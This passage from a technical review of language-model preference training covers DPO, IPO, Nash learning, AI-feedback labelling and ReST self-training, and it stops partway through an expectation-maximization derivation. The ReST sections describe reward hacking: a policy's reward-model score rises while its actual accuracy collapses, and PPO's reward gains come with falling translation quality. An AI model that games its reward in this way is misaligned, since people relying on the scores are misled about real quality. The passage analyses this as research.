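If the true preference is 80% but the dataset has only one label, DPO's optimum moves from the 80% column to the 100% column. At $\beta = 5$ that is a jump of 43 percentage points, compared with one point for IPO. But the same $\beta$ imposes a much stronger penalty under IPO, so comparing the two methods at equal $\beta$ isn't fair.

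RLHF has the same flaw in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that its reward model protects it in practice. Developers regularize the reward model, so it never reaches the infinite scores that would fit the data perfectly, and the policy trained on it stays closer to the reference. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model, although developers can still stop training early.

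The experiments in the paper are toy problems with three or four possible answers and no language model. In one, the dataset had three comparisons: answer $a$ beat $b$, $a$ beat $c$, and $b$ beat $c$. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always gave $a$, at every value of $\beta$ tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty was strong.

Another test used four answers with partly cyclic preferences. IPO picked the answer that beat each of the others 75% of the time. DPO picked one that lost to two of the others but beat the remaining one 99% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to that 99% win rate, but this explanation is doubtful because, if every pair appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, and DPO's exact optimum would be the same answer that IPO picked. Uneven sampling or incomplete training may have caused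 the difference. The experiments illustrate the overfitting problem, but they don't show that it harms real language models.

### GPO: one family of losses

Many of the same researchers then showed that DPO, IPO and the normalized version of SLiC's hinge loss differ in only one function. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of losses, GPO, as the average of $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the difference of log-ratios and $f$ is a convex function. $f$ must slope downwards at zero so that training begins by favouring the preferred answer.

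| Method | $f(z)$, where $z = \beta\rho$ | Slope at $z = 0$ | Slope at $z = 2$ | Slope at $z = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | −0.5 | −0.12 | −0.007 |
| SLiC (normalized) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | −2 | 2 | 8 |

(GPO's $\beta$ is twice the $\beta$ in the IPO formula above.)

While the slope of the loss is negative, training widens the gap between the two answers. The hinge loss therefore stops widening the gap at its margin, DPO never fully stops, and IPO narrows the gap if it grows too large. Close to the reference policy, any smooth loss in the family behaves like IPO with a rescaled $\beta$. The factor is one half for DPO, so DPO needs a larger $\beta$ than IPO to restrain the policy equally.

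None of these losses applies exactly the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. That penalty measures how far the policy drifts from the reference on answers it generates, while an offline loss can only restrain the policy on answers in the dataset. Tang and colleagues tracked both kinds of drift during training on the TL;DR summarization data. The two were well correlated while the policy stayed near the reference, but less so as it moved away. A policy can therefore stay close to the reference on the dataset while its own answers change a lot.

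To compare the losses, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the "gold" judge, similar to Gao and colleagues' artificial setting. They trained policies for 20,000 steps with many values of $\beta$ and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. For every loss, the gold win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the reference increased, and the peaks occurred at similar win rates and KL divergences. The squared losses did best with $\beta$ around 1, and most of the others with $\beta$ around 10. The losses were also roughly equal when PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries instead.

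This evidence comes from a single summarization task, but it suggests that IPO's advantage has more to do with tuning than with quality. Tang and colleagues suggest that DPO works reasonably well because real preferences are almost never deterministic. A dataset with one label per pair looks deterministic, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can still stop the gaps from growing indefinitely.

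### Nash learning: a policy that no other policy beats

IPO doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model, but it still gives every answer a single number, its average probability of beating an answer from $\mu$. IPO's optimal policy is the one RLHF would reach with that number as the reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population whose preferences can't be captured by a single number per answer.

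The population has three equally common kinds of reader, who choose among three answers. One kind always prefers answer 2 to answer 1, another always prefers 1 to 3, and the third always prefers 3 to 2. Each kind is indifferent about the other two pairs and picks at random. Overall, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3, and 3 beats 2, each in two-thirds of comparisons. Scores that matched these results would need $r_2 > r_1 > r_3 > r_2$, which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a tie for every pair. The cycle appears only when the readers' choices are combined, since no individual reader has cyclic preferences.

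Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which, like SLiC-HF's ranking model, reads two answers together and estimates how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. They then look for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to write the answer that people prefer. No other policy beats it more than half the time. In the example, it gives each answer a third of the time, whereas a policy that always gave answer 2 would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with answer 3. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first considering this goal.

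Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better. If the readers who prefer answer 2 to answer 1 fall slightly, to 30.3% of the population, answer 1 gets the highest reward by a tiny margin. RLHF without a KL penalty would then always give answer 1, while the equilibrium gives the three answers 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. But this contrast depends on leaving out the penalty. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, RLHF would give answer 1 only about 34% of the time.

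Average reward and win rate can disagree even when Bradley-Terry scores are perfectly accurate. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 1, and another writes answers that score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward but wins only 42% of comparisons against the first. Which policy is better depends on whether a developer cares more about occasional excellence or about usually being preferred.

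### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

When preferences are cyclic, a policy that trains against itself can go round in circles, moving to whichever answer beats its current favourite. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, steadies this process by mixing some of the reference policy into the opponent. (MD stands for mirror descent, a standard optimization method.) With a step size $\eta$, each update has two steps:

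1. Form the mixture $\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}$ of the current policy and the reference policy.
2. Multiply the mixture's probability for each answer by the exponential of $\eta$ times its chance of beating an answer from the mixture, then rescale: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta\,P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)\big)$.

In the cyclic example, suppose the policy currently gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and the reference gives each a third of the time. With $\eta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, mixing changes the probabilities to 57.3%, 21.3% and 21.3%. Against that mixture, answer 2 wins 56% of the time because it beats the most common answer, while answer 1 wins 50% and answer 3 wins 44%. The new policy gives the three answers with probabilities of 57.3%, 22.6% and 20.1%.

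If each update is exact and the step size shrinks on a set schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. This bound applies to the latest policy, not just to an average of all past ones, so a developer does not need to store many copies of a language model. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak. At $\beta = 0.1$, a thousand exact updates only guarantee a divergence below 0.8.

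Computing exact updates over all possible answers is infeasible for a language model, so the practical version samples one answer from the current policy and one from an approximate mixture of that policy and the SFT model. It then uses the preference model's estimate as the reward in reinforcement learning. With a mixing weight of 0, the policy plays against itself, and with a weight of 1, it always plays against the SFT model. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarization with PaLM 2 Large as the judge.

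| Weight on the SFT model | Win rate against SFT | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training only against the SFT model worked badly, perhaps because such a weak opponent soon stops providing useful feedback. Self-play roughly tied with RLHF. A little mixing did better, but results were uneven between mixing weights of 0.125 and 0.375, so the best weight is unclear. Munos and colleagues say the experiment isn't meant to show that either approach is superior. They didn't tune the methods extensively, and the quality of the preference model and the reward model could also affect the comparison.

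### IPO with fresh samples

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) connects IPO, which learns from a fixed dataset, to Nash-MD, which plays a game. It shows that IPO becomes a form of self-play if the current policy generates both answers in each pair and a preference model labels them. Ordinary IPO finds the best response to $\mu$, the policy that generated the dataset's answers. When $\mu$ is the current policy, training can settle only at a policy that is the best response to itself, which is the Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. Online DPO does not have this property in general.

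They also introduced IPO-MD, which samples both answers from a Nash-MD-style mixture. They trained 770-million-parameter policies to summarize news articles, using 3-billion-parameter reward and preference models. They ran each method with three random seeds and had PaLM 2 compare the summaries on 2,000 prompts at a time. All the methods in the table learned online.

| Method | Win rate against RLHF | Win rate against DPO |
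|---|---|---|
| IPO | 79.1% | 60.8% |
| IPO-MD | 77.8% | 60.0% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 48.0% |
| SLiC (normalized hinge) | 72.8% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 72.7% | n/a |

The RLHF column overstates the other methods' gains. Calandriello and colleagues selected the RLHF policy by its performance against the SFT model after 10,000 steps. They then chose the settings and checkpoint for every other method, from up to 30,000 steps, by win rate against that fixed RLHF policy. The comparisons with DPO are fairer, because DPO and the methods compared with it went through much the same selection and used a preference model.

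IPO and Nash-MD are both designed to find an equilibrium of the same kind of game, so a better goal can't explain IPO's lead. One plausible reason is that IPO learns from both answers in each pair, while Nash-MD learns from only one, which can make Nash-MD's updates noisier. Mixing in the reference policy did not measurably improve IPO. DPO and the hinge loss did about as well as Nash-MD without seeking an equilibrium, so these results are weak evidence that cyclic preferences matter for summaries.

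### Preferences between whole conversations

The methods described so far compare single answers, but the value of a reply can depend on what happens later in the conversation. A clarifying question may seem less helpful than an immediate answer, but the user's reply can make a much better answer possible. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) extended Nash learning to comparisons between complete conversations.

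Shani and colleagues' algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), values each possible reply at the probability that the conversation will end up preferred to one by the opposing policy, minus the KL penalty still to come. The opposing policy's conversation starts from the beginning, so a reply is judged against whole conversations and not just other continuations from the same point. The policy trains against itself, and Shani and colleagues proved that it converges to a Nash equilibrium in the exact setting. Munos and colleagues note that how fast it converges depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which can be tiny for a language model.

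Shani and colleagues tested MTPO with a T5 model in two simulated environments. In Education Dialogue, which they built by prompting Gemini, a teacher guides a student through a topic, and written principles of effective learning determine which conversation is preferable. MTPO outperformed both single-turn methods and a multi-turn version of RLHF in this environment. In Car Dealer, the model tries to sell a car for as much as possible, so the sale price provides an explicit reward. MTPO matched reinforcement learning on that reward even though it learned only from which of two conversations was better. The sale price fully measures success in this task, so the result suggests that learning from comparisons loses little performance when a single score would have been enough.

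### Is a single score good enough in practice?

A Bradley-Terry reward model can rank eight answers with eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. Such models also don't seem to lose much accuracy, at least on the one dataset in the SLiC-HF experiments, where the reward model was about two percentage points behind the pairwise ranker. Some of that gap may not come from cyclic preferences, since a model that reads two summaries side by side can also compare their details.

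Even when average accuracy is high, there could still be cycles in preferences among groups of people who disagree. To test this directly, researchers could collect human labels for all three pairs in many sets of three answers and measure how often cycles occur. They could then use the same algorithm to train policies on a reward model and on a preference model of similar accuracy. The summarization experiments above don't separate these factors.

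More recent evidence supports having an explicit model of preferences, whether or not it uses a single score. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments on why iterative versions of DPO usually beat the offline version, and identified the iterative procedure's explicit preference model as a key factor. Zhang's method, DP3O, trains such a model first, then gives the policy its estimated probabilities instead of win-or-lose labels. This also addresses the overfitting that motivated IPO. If the model estimates that 80% of people would prefer an answer, DPO's target gap between the two answers is finite, and its KL penalty works again.

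## Can AI labels replace human preference labels?

Most of the rankers and preference models described so far learned from human comparisons. With AI feedback, a language model rather than a person picks the better of two answers. If its choices are good enough, a developer can label data for a new task without hiring annotators, and can change the criteria by editing a prompt.

The idea comes from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which the AI company Anthropic trained a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. Instead, a language model compared the answers using a short list of written principles called a constitution. Anthropic still used human comparisons to train the assistant to be helpful, so its reward model learned from both kinds of labels. Anthropic did not test AI labels against human labels on the same task.

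Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI preference labels with human ones at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They posted the paper in September 2023 and revised it for a conference the following year. Their method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), keeps every stage of RLHF except the human labelling.

### From two answers to a soft label

The labeller was PaLM 2 Large, which Google had tuned to follow instructions but not to judge answers for these tasks. The policies and reward models came from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. For each pair of summaries, the procedure was:

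1. The prompt explains what makes a good summary, then gives the original post and two candidates, numbered 1 and 2.
2. The labeller writes an explanation of which candidate is better. This is chain-of-thought reasoning, and the researchers add it to the prompt.
3. The prompt now ends with "Preferred Summary=". The researchers read the probabilities that the labeller assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescale them to add up to one. Probabilities of 42% and 18% become a label of 70% to 30%.
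4. The labeller repeats the process with the candidates in the opposite order, and the researchers average the two results.

The last step averages the two orders because language models often favour an answer for its position. In the train example, answer B is correct with brief working, and answer C is long, confident and wrong. If the labeller gives B 70% when B comes first but only 40% when C comes first, it has preferred the first answer both times. The average is 55% for B, a weak preference for the right answer.

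The reward model trains on this soft label directly. Its loss is lowest when B scores $\log(0.55/0.45) = 0.2$ points higher than C. With a hard label of "B wins", training would keep pushing the two scores apart, which is the overfitting problem that motivated IPO.

The policy then trains with a version of REINFORCE that uses a value network as its baseline, plus a KL penalty.

### How well did the labels match human choices?

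Position bias was much worse in smaller labellers. Lee and colleagues measured it on summaries, along with how often each labeller agreed with the human choice:

| Labeller | Agreement with people | Picked the same position in both orders | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |

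Averaging over both orders of the answers prevents position from deciding the label. But if the labelling model nearly always picks the second answer, the averaged label is close to 50:50 and the reward model learns little from it.

The AI labeller agreed with human judges 78% of the time, which Lee and colleagues compare with agreement of 73% to 77% between human judges on the same dataset. This comparison favours the AI labeller because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human judge was highly confident. People would probably agree with one another more often on those pairs too.

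The choice of prompt made a small difference. For summaries, detailed instructions and reasoning raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. For helpful dialogue, reasoning with a one-line instruction worked best, at 69.1%. For harmless dialogue, the best prompt had two worked examples and no reasoning, and reached 72.1%. Worked examples lowered agreement on the other two tasks, and eight of them cut it to 69.8% for summaries. Sampling 16 explanations and averaging the verdicts also lowered agreement.

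Lee and colleagues chose between these prompts using 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled comparisons per task, so RLAIF used some human labels in these experiments, though far fewer than RLHF.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect guide to how useful the labels are. Lee and colleagues trained one summarization policy with labels from the simplest prompt and another with labels from the best prompt. Human raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after a correction for length, even though its reward model matched held-out human choices less often (74.2%, compared with 77.9% for the first policy's reward model).

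Other researchers have tried to get better labels from small models. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer the question itself before it criticizes the candidates and picks one. On the train question, working out 2 hours 35 minutes first would help the labeller reject C, but if it made the same mistake as C, it would probably prefer C. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) first trains a weak model on some labelled comparisons, then uses it to label a much larger set.

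### The human evaluations

People compared the finished policies on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. The RLHF policies were trained on human labels for the same datasets, and the SFT policies had no preference training. The length-controlled figures estimate the win rate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-controlled | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-controlled |
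|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

RLAIF and RLHF had almost identical results. RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF's 161, compared with 132 for SFT. Correcting for length removes more than half of each method's advantage over SFT on summaries. The correction uses a simple statistical model of how length affects raters' choices, and Lee and colleagues warn that it's imperfect. It may also discount some real quality, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

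For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and rated 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% of RLHF's and 64% of SFT's. RLAIF's lead over RLHF is statistically significant, but a policy that refused every request would score close to 100% on this measure. The goal in *Constitutional AI* was an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, and the harmless rate doesn't separate evasive responses from harmless ones that engage with the request.

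Lee and colleagues conclude that RLAIF performs on a par with RLHF because the differences they found weren't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the methods are equal. Across all their experiments, they collected about 2,000 sets of answers, and three people rated each set. One of their significance tests gave a p-value of 0.07 for win rates of 71% and 68%, which suggests that each comparison used about 1,500 ratings, or 500 sets. A 50% win rate would then have a margin of error between 2.5 points, if the three raters chose independently, and 4.4 points, if they always agreed. One method could actually be winning 53% or 54% of the time.

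Results also varied between rounds of evaluation. RLHF's length-controlled win rate over SFT on summaries was 67% in a separate experiment, compared with 61% in the main one. So "on a par" is best read as "within a few points, for short answers from a small model".

The range of tasks is narrow as well. Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither RLHF nor RLAIF meaningfully improved on SFT. They noticed that some RLHF summaries contained plausible but invented details, such as the author's age, and that some RLAIF summaries had run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 examples, they found no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

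If the two kinds of label are about equally useful, cost matters a lot. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling one pair of summaries cost \$0.06 with AI and \$0.67 with a human, or about \$6,000 and \$67,000 for 100,000 pairs. The AI estimate includes reading each pair in both orders, but it uses OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4 rather than the price of the PaLM 2 model that wrote the labels. The human estimate uses Google Cloud's rate for simple classification and leaves out the cost of training the raters, and specialist raters would cost more.

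### Asking for a score during training

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from, so the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. A developer can keep collecting labels and retraining the reward model, but that takes time.

Their alternative, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), has no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the labeller reads each new answer and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers again use token probabilities instead of a single written number:

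$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the labeller assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. Position bias can't arise because the labeller sees only one answer at a time.

The disadvantage of d-RLAIF is that the labeller has to run throughout training. In ordinary RLAIF, it labels the dataset once, so even a very large model can be practical. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy, as the labeller for d-RLAIF. They also ran ordinary RLAIF with this small labeller.

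| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-controlled | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF with same-size labeller, against SFT | 68% | 59% | n/a |
| d-RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% |
| d-RLAIF against RLAIF with same-size labeller | 60% | 56% | n/a |

The small labeller agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but the policy trained on its labels did about as well as the one trained on PaLM 2 Large's labels. Both scored 59% after length control, possibly because a reward model trained on tens of thousands of noisy labels averages out many of the random errors. It wouldn't average out a consistent error, such as a bias toward confident answers.

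On helpful dialogue, the labeller and the initial policy were the same model, so d-RLAIF improved the model using its own feedback. This is possible because a model's answers to a prompt vary in quality. If the model can identify the better ones, even unreliably, training can make them more likely. Google DeepMind's later work on online AI feedback also uses a labeller during training, but there the labeller compares two answers.

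Switching from comparisons to scores may also change which answers get rewarded. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both kinds of feedback on the same pairs and found that the two disagreed in 60% of cases, for both human and AI labellers. (This presumably counts pairs with equal ratings as disagreements, since random choices between two options would disagree only half the time.) The form of feedback also strongly affected which trained models did well in evaluation. d-RLAIF's advantage over ordinary RLAIF could therefore come from the scoring format as well as from avoiding staleness, and the experiment comparing the two methods doesn't separate these effects.

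### Is the labeller just a better teacher?

By early 2024, developers of open models were commonly using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to label preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argued that this mismatch explained virtually all of the improvement from AI feedback. A developer with access to GPT-4 could have it write the SFT answers instead and skip the preference training.

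They took about 46,000 single-turn conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations with answers from GPT-3.5. They also had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude answer the same prompts. They then trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, in three main ways:

- **SFT with the weaker teacher:** imitate GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
- **AI feedback:** imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then train with DPO on comparisons for the other 90%, labelled by GPT-4 or Claude.
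- **SFT with the stronger teacher:** imitate answers to all the prompts from whichever model had labelled the comparisons.

Each comparison in the AI feedback dataset paired an answer from the SFT model with one from its teacher, because this worked better than pairing two answers from the SFT model. The model that labelled the comparisons also judged the results on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. Sharma and colleagues expected this to favour AI feedback, since the policy had been trained on the same model's labels.

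For most of the models, adding AI feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But SFT alone on answers from GPT-4, the stronger teacher, matched or beat that result for every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the comparisons, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude.

These experiments used DPO, whereas Lee and colleagues used online reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PPO on Mistral 7B for the NeurIPS version of their paper. PPO with GPT-4's feedback added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, though Sharma and colleagues suspect that their limited computing budget reduced PPO's gain. SFT on GPT-4's answers did much better than PPO, but the reported figure of about 20 points could be either SFT's gain or its lead over PPO.

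Their explanation is that preference training is limited by the answers the policy already writes. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy makes an answer that scores 5 points higher than the rest about 150 times as likely, relative to them, as it was under the SFT model. An answer that the SFT model writes once in a million attempts would still be extremely rare. SFT on a strong teacher's answers can teach the model such an answer directly.

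Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation of 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers typically ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training the student to imitate the teacher gave a higher average reward than training it on 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers. They noted that the result could reverse if the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher.

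When two models' preference datasets were swapped, however, the choice of pretrained model mattered far more than which model's answers were in the comparisons. Mistral 7B scored 68.5% with Llama 7B's data and 71.1% with its own, while Llama 7B scored 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own.

The evaluation may also be biased, because a model trained to imitate GPT-4 may pick up its style, and GPT-4 may rate answers that resemble its own more highly. Using Claude as both teacher and judge has the same problem. Human raters would have made the comparison more convincing.

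### Does the same-size result answer the criticism?

Lee and colleagues' experiment with a same-size labeller shows that the labeller doesn't have to be bigger than the policy. Sharma and colleagues' argument is about a different gap, between the labeller and whoever wrote the SFT answers. For the summarization task, Reddit users wrote those answers, and raters preferred the main RLAIF policy's summaries to theirs 79% of the time. Even PaLM 2 Extra-Small might write better summaries than many Reddit users. If so, fine-tuning on its summaries might have worked as well as RLAIF, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

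Lee and colleagues' d-RLAIF result on helpful dialogue is better evidence that AI labels do more than help a policy imitate a stronger model. The labeller and the initial policy were the same model, and training a model on an unfiltered sample of its own answers would, on average, leave it unchanged. Human raters still preferred the d-RLAIF policy over the initial policy 66% of the time. Imitation can't easily explain that improvement, though this is a single experiment on one task, and correcting for length in other helpful dialogue comparisons lowered the win rate by up to three points.

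The two papers are therefore compatible. A developer with access to a much stronger model should try fine-tuning on that model's answers before paying for AI feedback. Fine-tuning may even be cheaper, since writing a summary requires reading the post once and producing a sentence or two. To label one pair of summaries, Lee and colleagues' labeller twice read about 830 tokens and wrote a 61-token explanation. A developer training its own strongest model has no better model to imitate, so AI feedback is more useful in that case.

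Sharma and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so human comparisons can contain information that human-written answers lack. Sharma and colleagues also accept that AI feedback could work well if the labels are good and the comparisons include good enough answers.

### Mixing cheap AI labels with scarce human ones

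AI labels also reflect the labelling model's other biases, and reinforcement learning may amplify them. Lee and colleagues recommend that carefully trained human experts remain the standard in areas such as medicine, law and employment. Since AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human ones, an obvious compromise is to use human labels only where they add the most.

Lee and colleagues tried pooling human and AI labels once, and it didn't help. They trained a summarization reward model on the human-labelled dataset plus AI-labelled comparisons, and the resulting policy beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that wasn't significant. They suggest that using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and human labels afterwards, might work better.

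*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies the case with many AI labels and few human ones. It treats the AI labeller as biased whenever its probability of preferring an answer differs from people's. More AI labels reduce random error but not this bias. Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 52% of the time and an AI labeller does so 61% of the time. A million AI labels would give a very precise estimate of 61%. If people also labelled a few hundred of the same pairs, a developer could estimate the nine-point gap and subtract it.

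Another approach is to choose which comparisons people should label. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a router called HyPER that sends each comparison to either a person or a language model. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, then picks one based on those predictions. Miranda and colleagues report that this produces better labels than using either source alone. They tested the resulting reward models directly and with best-of-N sampling. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) points out that these tests do not show whether the benefit carries over to policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

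In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, a fast reward model trained on human preferences scores most answers during reinforcement learning, and a slower, more capable language model judges those where the reward model is uncertain. Like d-RLAIF, this addresses the problem of a policy producing answers unlike those its reward model was trained on, but it doesn't require the slower model to judge every answer.

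*Who Should We Listen to More?*, from October 2026, examines whose preferences AI labels get wrong. An AI labeller can match the average person well and still misjudge what a particular group wants. The method uses a limited number of human labels for selected comparisons and the AI labeller's probabilities for the rest, then trains a policy on both with DPO. It selects the comparisons for humans to label by their estimated effect on social welfare, a measure that combines how well the labels serve each of several personas representing different kinds of people. Two sets of labels with the same overall accuracy can therefore score differently on this measure if one is much less accurate for a particular persona.

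## How far can a model improve by training on its own best outputs?

In self-training, the policy generates many answers to each prompt, a scorer selects the good ones, and the policy learns to imitate them, as in SFT. Zhao and colleagues' SLiC-HF experiments included one round of this as a baseline, and it helped much less than the ranking loss did. Two Google DeepMind papers from later in 2023 tested whether stricter filtering and repeated rounds could produce larger gains.

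### Grow and Improve

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, divided training into Grow and Improve steps. In a Grow step, the current policy generates many outputs for every input, and a reward model scores them. In an Improve step, the policy trains on the outputs that score above a threshold. The developer then raises the threshold and runs another Improve step on the same scored outputs, starting from the latest policy. Each Improve step uses a lower learning rate than the one before, because the higher threshold leaves a smaller dataset, which is easier to overfit. After several Improve steps, the latest policy can generate a new dataset in a second Grow step.

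Sampling takes a lot of compute, so training on each batch of outputs several times makes better use of it. The original human-written examples stay in the pool to keep the policy from drifting too far, but they must also pass the threshold.

Suppose the SFT model answers the train question ten times, in exact proportion to its probabilities, and the policy learns to reproduce perfectly the answers that pass a score threshold. The first threshold should be above the current average score of 1.3, so that imitating those answers raises the average.

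| Step | Answers kept | Policy afterwards | Average score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | 4 A, 3 B, 1 C, 2 D | unchanged | 1.3 | 70% |
| Improve, threshold 1.5 | 3 B, 1 C | 75% B, 25% C | 2.25 | 75% |
| Improve, threshold 2.5 | 1 C | 100% C | 3 | 0% |

The score rises at every step, but accuracy rises a little and then collapses, because the reward model overrates C. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in RLHF. A real run would change more gradually, since fine-tuning doesn't make the model copy its training data perfectly and the original examples dilute the model's own outputs.

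### The translation experiments

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, using small models. Their reward model was a version of Metric X that scores a translation against its source sentence, without a human reference.

| Dataset | Languages | Translations sampled per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| IWSLT 2014 | German to English | 100 |
| WMT 2020 | Chinese to English | 25 |
| Web Domain (internal to Google) | English to Chinese | 1,000 |

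Each Improve step raised the average reward on all three datasets. Plain imitation of the filtered outputs also earned higher rewards than the more complicated offline reinforcement learning losses they tried. On the German dataset, they compared ReST with PPO:

| Training | Average reward (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
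| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

PPO generated 24 million distinct samples, compared with 16 million for ReST's single Grow step, so ReST's six-point lead didn't come from more data. The PPO policy also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, while ReST's BLEU score stayed the same. Gulcehre and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking. But PPO gained less than one point on the score it was trained to maximize, which suggests that it was a weak baseline. ReST also reduces sampling more than training, since each Improve step ran for 500,000 gradient updates.

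Human raters then scored translations from the supervised model and several versions of ReST on a scale from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but the raters' ranking of the versions differed from the reward model's. Training with one Grow step got the best human ratings, even though a second step had added 5.3 points of reward on the German dataset.

The reward model's weaknesses help explain the difference. It had learned mostly from good translations. Its scores for poor ones were erratic, and repeating a sentence sometimes raised the score. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings of the latest policy's outputs and retraining the reward model between Grow steps, but they left this for future work.

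### Self-training as expectation-maximization

A verifiable reward avoids most of these scoring errors. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used one to train models on maths and coding problems. They called their method ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization (EM), a standard algorithm for fitting statistical models with unobserved variables.

Let $O=1$ mean that an answer succeeds, with a probability that increases with its reward. The policy's log-probability of success on a prompt is

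$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) = \log \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, P(O=1 \mid x,y)$$

The sum covers every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, and this gives a lower bound for any distribution $q$ over answers:

$$\log P(O=1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log P(O=1 \mid x,y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

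EM raises this bound by alternating between two steps:

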